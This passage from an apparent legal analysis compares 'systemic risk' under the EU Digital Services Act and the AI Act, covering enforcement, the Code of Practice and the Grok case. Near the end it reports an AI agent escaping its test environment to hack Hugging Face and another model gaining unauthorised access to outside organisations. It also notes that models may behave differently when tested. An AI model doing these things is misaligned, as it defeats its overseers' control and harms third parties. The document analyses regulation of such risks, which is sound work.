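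Officials called the case a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The Act would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Husovec recommends roughly this sequence, in which evidence gathered under the DSA goes to the legislature. But according to Martin, the Commission is using Article 35 to seek a similar change from TikTok, for adults as well as children, before legislators have voted on the narrower rule. Palumbo could fairly cite that as an executive body making the political choice first.

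All these design cases are preliminary. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have issued no final decision finding a breach on the basis of well-being or civic discourse. The closest is the TikTok Lite case, which ended in 2024 with binding commitments from TikTok but no ruling that it had broken the law. Until the Commission adopts a decision on a contested value and a court reviews it, Griffin's prediction about business models is in doubt but not refuted.

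### Lawful speech

The most serious evidence of overreach is still Breton's 2023 appeal to platforms over Gaza content. Some Hamas-related content is illegal in the EU, but much disinformation is not, so if Breton's open letters were demands, they crossed Husovec's line. The letters were not binding, but they came from the commissioner whose department would investigate the companies. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* records objections from civil society groups, which had good reason to worry about the effect on posts about Palestine. EFF worries more generally that open categories let regulators supply their own definitions when an issue becomes politically salient.

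American critics go further and call the DSA censorship. After the Zalando ruling, a Commission spokesperson replied that the DSA applies to all platforms, including European ones, according to European Interest's *Fashion retailer Zalando loses EU court battle*. That answers a charge of discrimination against American companies but not the charge of censorship, since a law that treats all companies alike can still suppress speech.

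The formal decisions are a better answer. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the site's paid blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Temu and AliExpress decisions concern goods. In the TikTok case, officials stressed that they were not asking the company to remove any videos. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's commitments of November 2026. These make it easier to report illegal posts but also to challenge Meta's moderation, which should help people whose lawful posts are removed.

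None of these measures orders a platform to suppress a lawful opinion, so they give little support to the accusation of censorship. They are weaker evidence about informal pressure. Breton's letters are known because he published them, but if a company quietly demoted political posts after a call or a confidential request from Brussels, there would be no decision to read or appeal.

### Is the meaning settling?

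If Eder is right, successive reports should be making the duties more definite. The yearly reports of the European Board for Digital Services were supposed to help. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) found the first of these, from November 2025, largely descriptive. Its chapter on risks follows the four areas of Article 34 in order, without ranking them or comparing countries. The report lists mitigation measures but does not assess whether they work.

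The companies' own reports are hard to compare. Watolla found that very few companies define systemic risk, and that the definitions they give mostly repeat the Act. In the 2024 reports, Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale, so readers can learn little by comparing a "medium" risk on one platform with a "medium" risk on another.

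The Board did extend the area of civic discourse, elections and public security to cover the treatment of public figures, and disinformation during crises and disasters, because companies and civil society groups had reported such risks. Watolla objects that nobody can trace which of them reported what. The extension could be an example of Eder's loop or Griffin's "legal endogeneity", but outsiders cannot tell without knowing who reported each risk.

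The Board recorded both sides of the hardest conflicts. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, quotes its warning that "over-moderation" may harm civic discourse, and its conclusion that AI moderation "may both represent a risk factor and a mitigation measure". Scott reads the emphasis on free speech as a tactical response to American criticism. A company deciding whether to show people less political content would find no answer in the Board's statements.

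Progress has been greatest on the protection of minors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that most companies in 2026 compared their practices with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which they had not done a year earlier. Meta described the guidelines as "fully integrated". Snapchat added two risks to its assessment, use of the app by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. On other risks, companies can still choose definitions that flatter them. X, which is under investigation over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot, described such images mostly as something people make with other companies' tools.

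Pornhub refused for the second year to check the age of every visitor. It argued that checks would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and again found the company non-compliant on protecting minors. X replaced FTI after a critical audit, so at least one auditor has kept challenging its clients' judgement on a contested trade-off.

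The Act itself does not rank child protection above adults' privacy. Companies and auditors now have a clearer idea of what the Commission expects, but only from guidelines that the Commission wrote and no parliament voted on. The guidelines make the duty more predictable, which weakens Griffin's argument about company discretion, but they do not answer Palumbo's objection.

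## The same term in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also uses the term "systemic risk", and defines it. The term appears in Chapter V, which regulates general-purpose AI models. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. Only developers of the most capable models have duties concerning systemic risk. If the DSA's main defect is a missing definition, the AI Act should be much less open to the critique.

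### A definition tied to capability

Point 65 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build products on a model and the customers who use those products.

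The condition about capabilities has no counterpart in the DSA. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models, so the definition leaves out harms that weaker models cause just as easily. Almost any language model can write spam, for example, but far fewer can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a bank's software. The definition does not settle whether a difference in degree makes a risk "specific" to a newer model, such as when an old model can write a scam email but a new one can hold thousands of tailored conversations at once.

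The value chain condition is closer to the idea of systemic risk in finance than anything in the DSA is. If a hospital, a bank and a school all use products built on one model, a flaw in the model can affect all three, much as banks that hold the same mortgages can fail together.

The list of protected values, however, is indeterminate, like the DSA's. It omits civic discourse but includes "society as a whole", which is broader, and the AI Act does not explain what harms society or when an impact becomes "significant". The definition therefore narrows the causes of systemic risk much more than the kinds of harm.

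### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 51, also in the European Commission's edition, a model falls under the systemic risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about

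6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is well above the threshold.

A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria it lists include the model's capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools. These criteria leave the Commission some discretion, but most developers can tell in advance whether the rules cover them, as platforms can from the DSA's threshold of 45 million users.

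The compute threshold will become outdated unless the Commission updates it. Capabilities are judged high-impact by comparison with the most advanced models, but the threshold is fixed at 10^25, and more developers pass it each year. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Act's safety code assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold only to reflect the state of the art. That is a much narrower task than deciding what healthy public debate looks like, so Palumbo's objection has little force here.

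Article 55 sets out the duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and protect them against theft and hacking. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Article 55 does not list those risks or state how far a developer must reduce them. Unlike Article 35 of the DSA, it does not require mitigation to be reasonable, proportionate and effective. A developer may therefore be certain that it must manage systemic risks without knowing which ones count or how much risk is acceptable.

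### Four named risks, and limits that developers set

The Code of Practice, published in 2025, fills much of this gap. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists, and those who do not sign it must show the Commission that they comply in some other way. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to assess four risks for every covered model:

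- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for example if a model makes such weapons much easier to build;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation, the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

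Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They list candidates under five headings, which closely follow the values in Article 3(65), then examine the nature and sources of each and decide which qualify. They must draw on examples that include privacy, discrimination, democratic processes, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". A company could reasonably end up with a very short list or a very long one.

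For each of the four named risks, the developer then defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain which tiers are acceptable and why, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before proceeding, and may have to withhold or withdraw the model. Unlike platforms under the DSA, signatories must describe in advance the conditions under which they would not release a model. Griffin doubted that a platform assessing itself would ever conclude that it should close down.

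Developers write those conditions themselves, though. Suppose a test shows that 10% of untrained volunteers can complete one step in making a dangerous virus with a model's help, compared with 5% without it. The increase is a fact about the model, but whether it is acceptable depends on how one weighs a small chance of catastrophe against the model's value to medical researchers. One developer may set its limit at 8% and another at 20%. The AI Office can challenge either figure, but the Code does not specify what the limit should be.

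The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as best, which comes close to writing legal endogeneity into the rules. Signatories must often go beyond best practice to the "state of the art", but that too depends largely on research inside the same companies. The Code also allows lighter treatment of a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". Any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The level of risk companies had already chosen can thus become a baseline for later models.

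The Code makes the duty much more definite, which answers part of the indeterminacy critique, but the duty still depends on value choices. The drafters chose the four named risks after consulting companies, civil society and other experts, and the developers choose the limits.

### The weaker place of fundamental rights

The drafters' choice was controversial. Recital 110 of the Act lists discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy as possible systemic risks, along with weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models. A draft of the Code nevertheless made assessment of many of the risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. In March 2025, several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act protested that a code could not narrow what legislators had agreed. Under the final version, signatories must consider such risks when compiling their lists but may conclude that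 none of them is systemic, whereas they must treat cyber offence as systemic.

The case for the narrower focus rests partly on the definition. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs call the link to the most advanced capabilities the definition's "core component", and they want the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. A model need not be advanced to discriminate against job applicants, so on this reading discrimination belongs under other rules. The practical argument is that a company with a limited number of skilled evaluators may do more good by testing for a few severe and irreversible harms than by writing a paragraph on every right in the Charter, which is roughly what some platforms did in their reports.

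I would expect the practical argument to persuade more critics if the other rules were in force.

The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but an amending law adopted in July 2026 postponed them. Until those duties apply, "other rules" mainly means data protection and anti-discrimination law.

### One regulatory model or two?

Palumbo treats the DSA and the AI Act as a single regulatory model because they share the features that trouble him most. Both protect public interests of great political significance as well as individual rights, and both give the Commission direct powers of supervision and enforcement. In his view, companies and the Commission jointly become "systemic risk managers", who may add values that the law does not list, such as sustainability. The Code's inclusion of non-human welfare supports this point, because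 Article 3(65) does not mention it.

The comparison is weaker on speech. Unlike platforms, AI developers do not police what users say to the public. If a developer stops its model from drafting campaign messages for fear of manipulation, users can still write and publish the messages themselves. If a platform demotes those messages, fewer people see them. The difference shrinks as more people get their news from chatbots, because a developer's decisions about how its model answers political questions then shape what they read.

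The named risks also differ in how easily they can be measured. To test for cyber offence, an evaluator can have a model attack a copy of a company's network and see whether it breaks in. Loss of control is harder to test because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and the Code requires developers to guard against this. Manipulation is the hardest to measure. Researchers can count how many people changed their minds after talking to a model, but calling the change a "distortion" requires a view of where fair persuasion ends. The AI Act therefore has much the same difficulty with manipulation as the DSA has with civic discourse.

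The Code's outside checks are stronger than the DSA's in some ways. It generally requires independent evaluators to test the model itself, whereas the platforms' auditors have mostly examined documents. Evaluators may not depend financially on the developer. The developer may not retaliate against those who test a released model in good faith, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. But the developer selects the evaluators, and it may go ahead without them before release if an early search finds nobody qualified. The public also sees less than under the DSA, because developers need to publish only summaries of their risk reports, and only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Eder's loop of published assessment and criticism would therefore have less published material to draw on.

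### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It can demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The AI Office alone enforces these rules (European Parliament, Members' Research Service, 2026).

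The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

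Two of the known requests concern incidents from the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

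Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and each side can cite its wording. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, yet Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development". It is therefore less clear which models the rules cover than the compute threshold suggests. But few people would dispute that the rules should address harms like hacking by an AI agent, so these cases do not test the vaguer values in Article 3(65).

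As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have announced no fine or finding of breach under the systemic risk rules. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. A small team will find it harder to question a developer's tests and limits, which makes regulatory capture more likely.

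### Grok on X

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into X, the social network of xAI's sister company, so both the DSA and the AI Act may apply to it. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says Grok generated at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

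Under the DSA, X is accountable for how Grok affects its platform. The Commission can ask whether X assessed the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors, and whether its mitigation measures were adequate. Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual reports and none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X could not leave it out of the reports.

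Under the AI Act, xAI, as the model's developer, would have to show that it had tested the model and managed its systemic risks. This assumes that the model exceeds the compute threshold, as a leading model almost certainly does. But much weaker software could undress people in photographs years before Grok, so the risk may not be specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act requires, even though the Code lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among its examples. The AI Act, unlike the DSA, defines systemic risk, but its answer in this case is less certain.

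The AI Act's recital 118 is meant to prevent duplication. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118*, a model embedded in a very large platform falls under the DSA's risk management rules, and the Commission should presume that the corresponding AI Act duties are fulfilled unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The DSA covers sexualised images, so the presumption would probably apply to them. It might not apply if Grok could help someone build a biological weapon. The recital does not address whether xAI could rely on an assessment that X never made, though allowing this would make little sense. It also may not cover Grok's separate app, which is not embedded in X.

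The Commission's DSA investigation into Grok was still open in early December 2026. (It is separate from the December 2025 fine, which X is contesting in court with the US government's support, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.)

The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dealt with the images directly. They left the definition of systemic risk unchanged but banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect in the first week of December. It covers systems designed for the purpose and those that foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new rule when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. Palumbo's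 argument supports the opposite view, at least on who should decide. Regulators will still have to interpret "reasonable and adequate", but they no longer have to establish that the images are a systemic risk before acting against the system that makes them.
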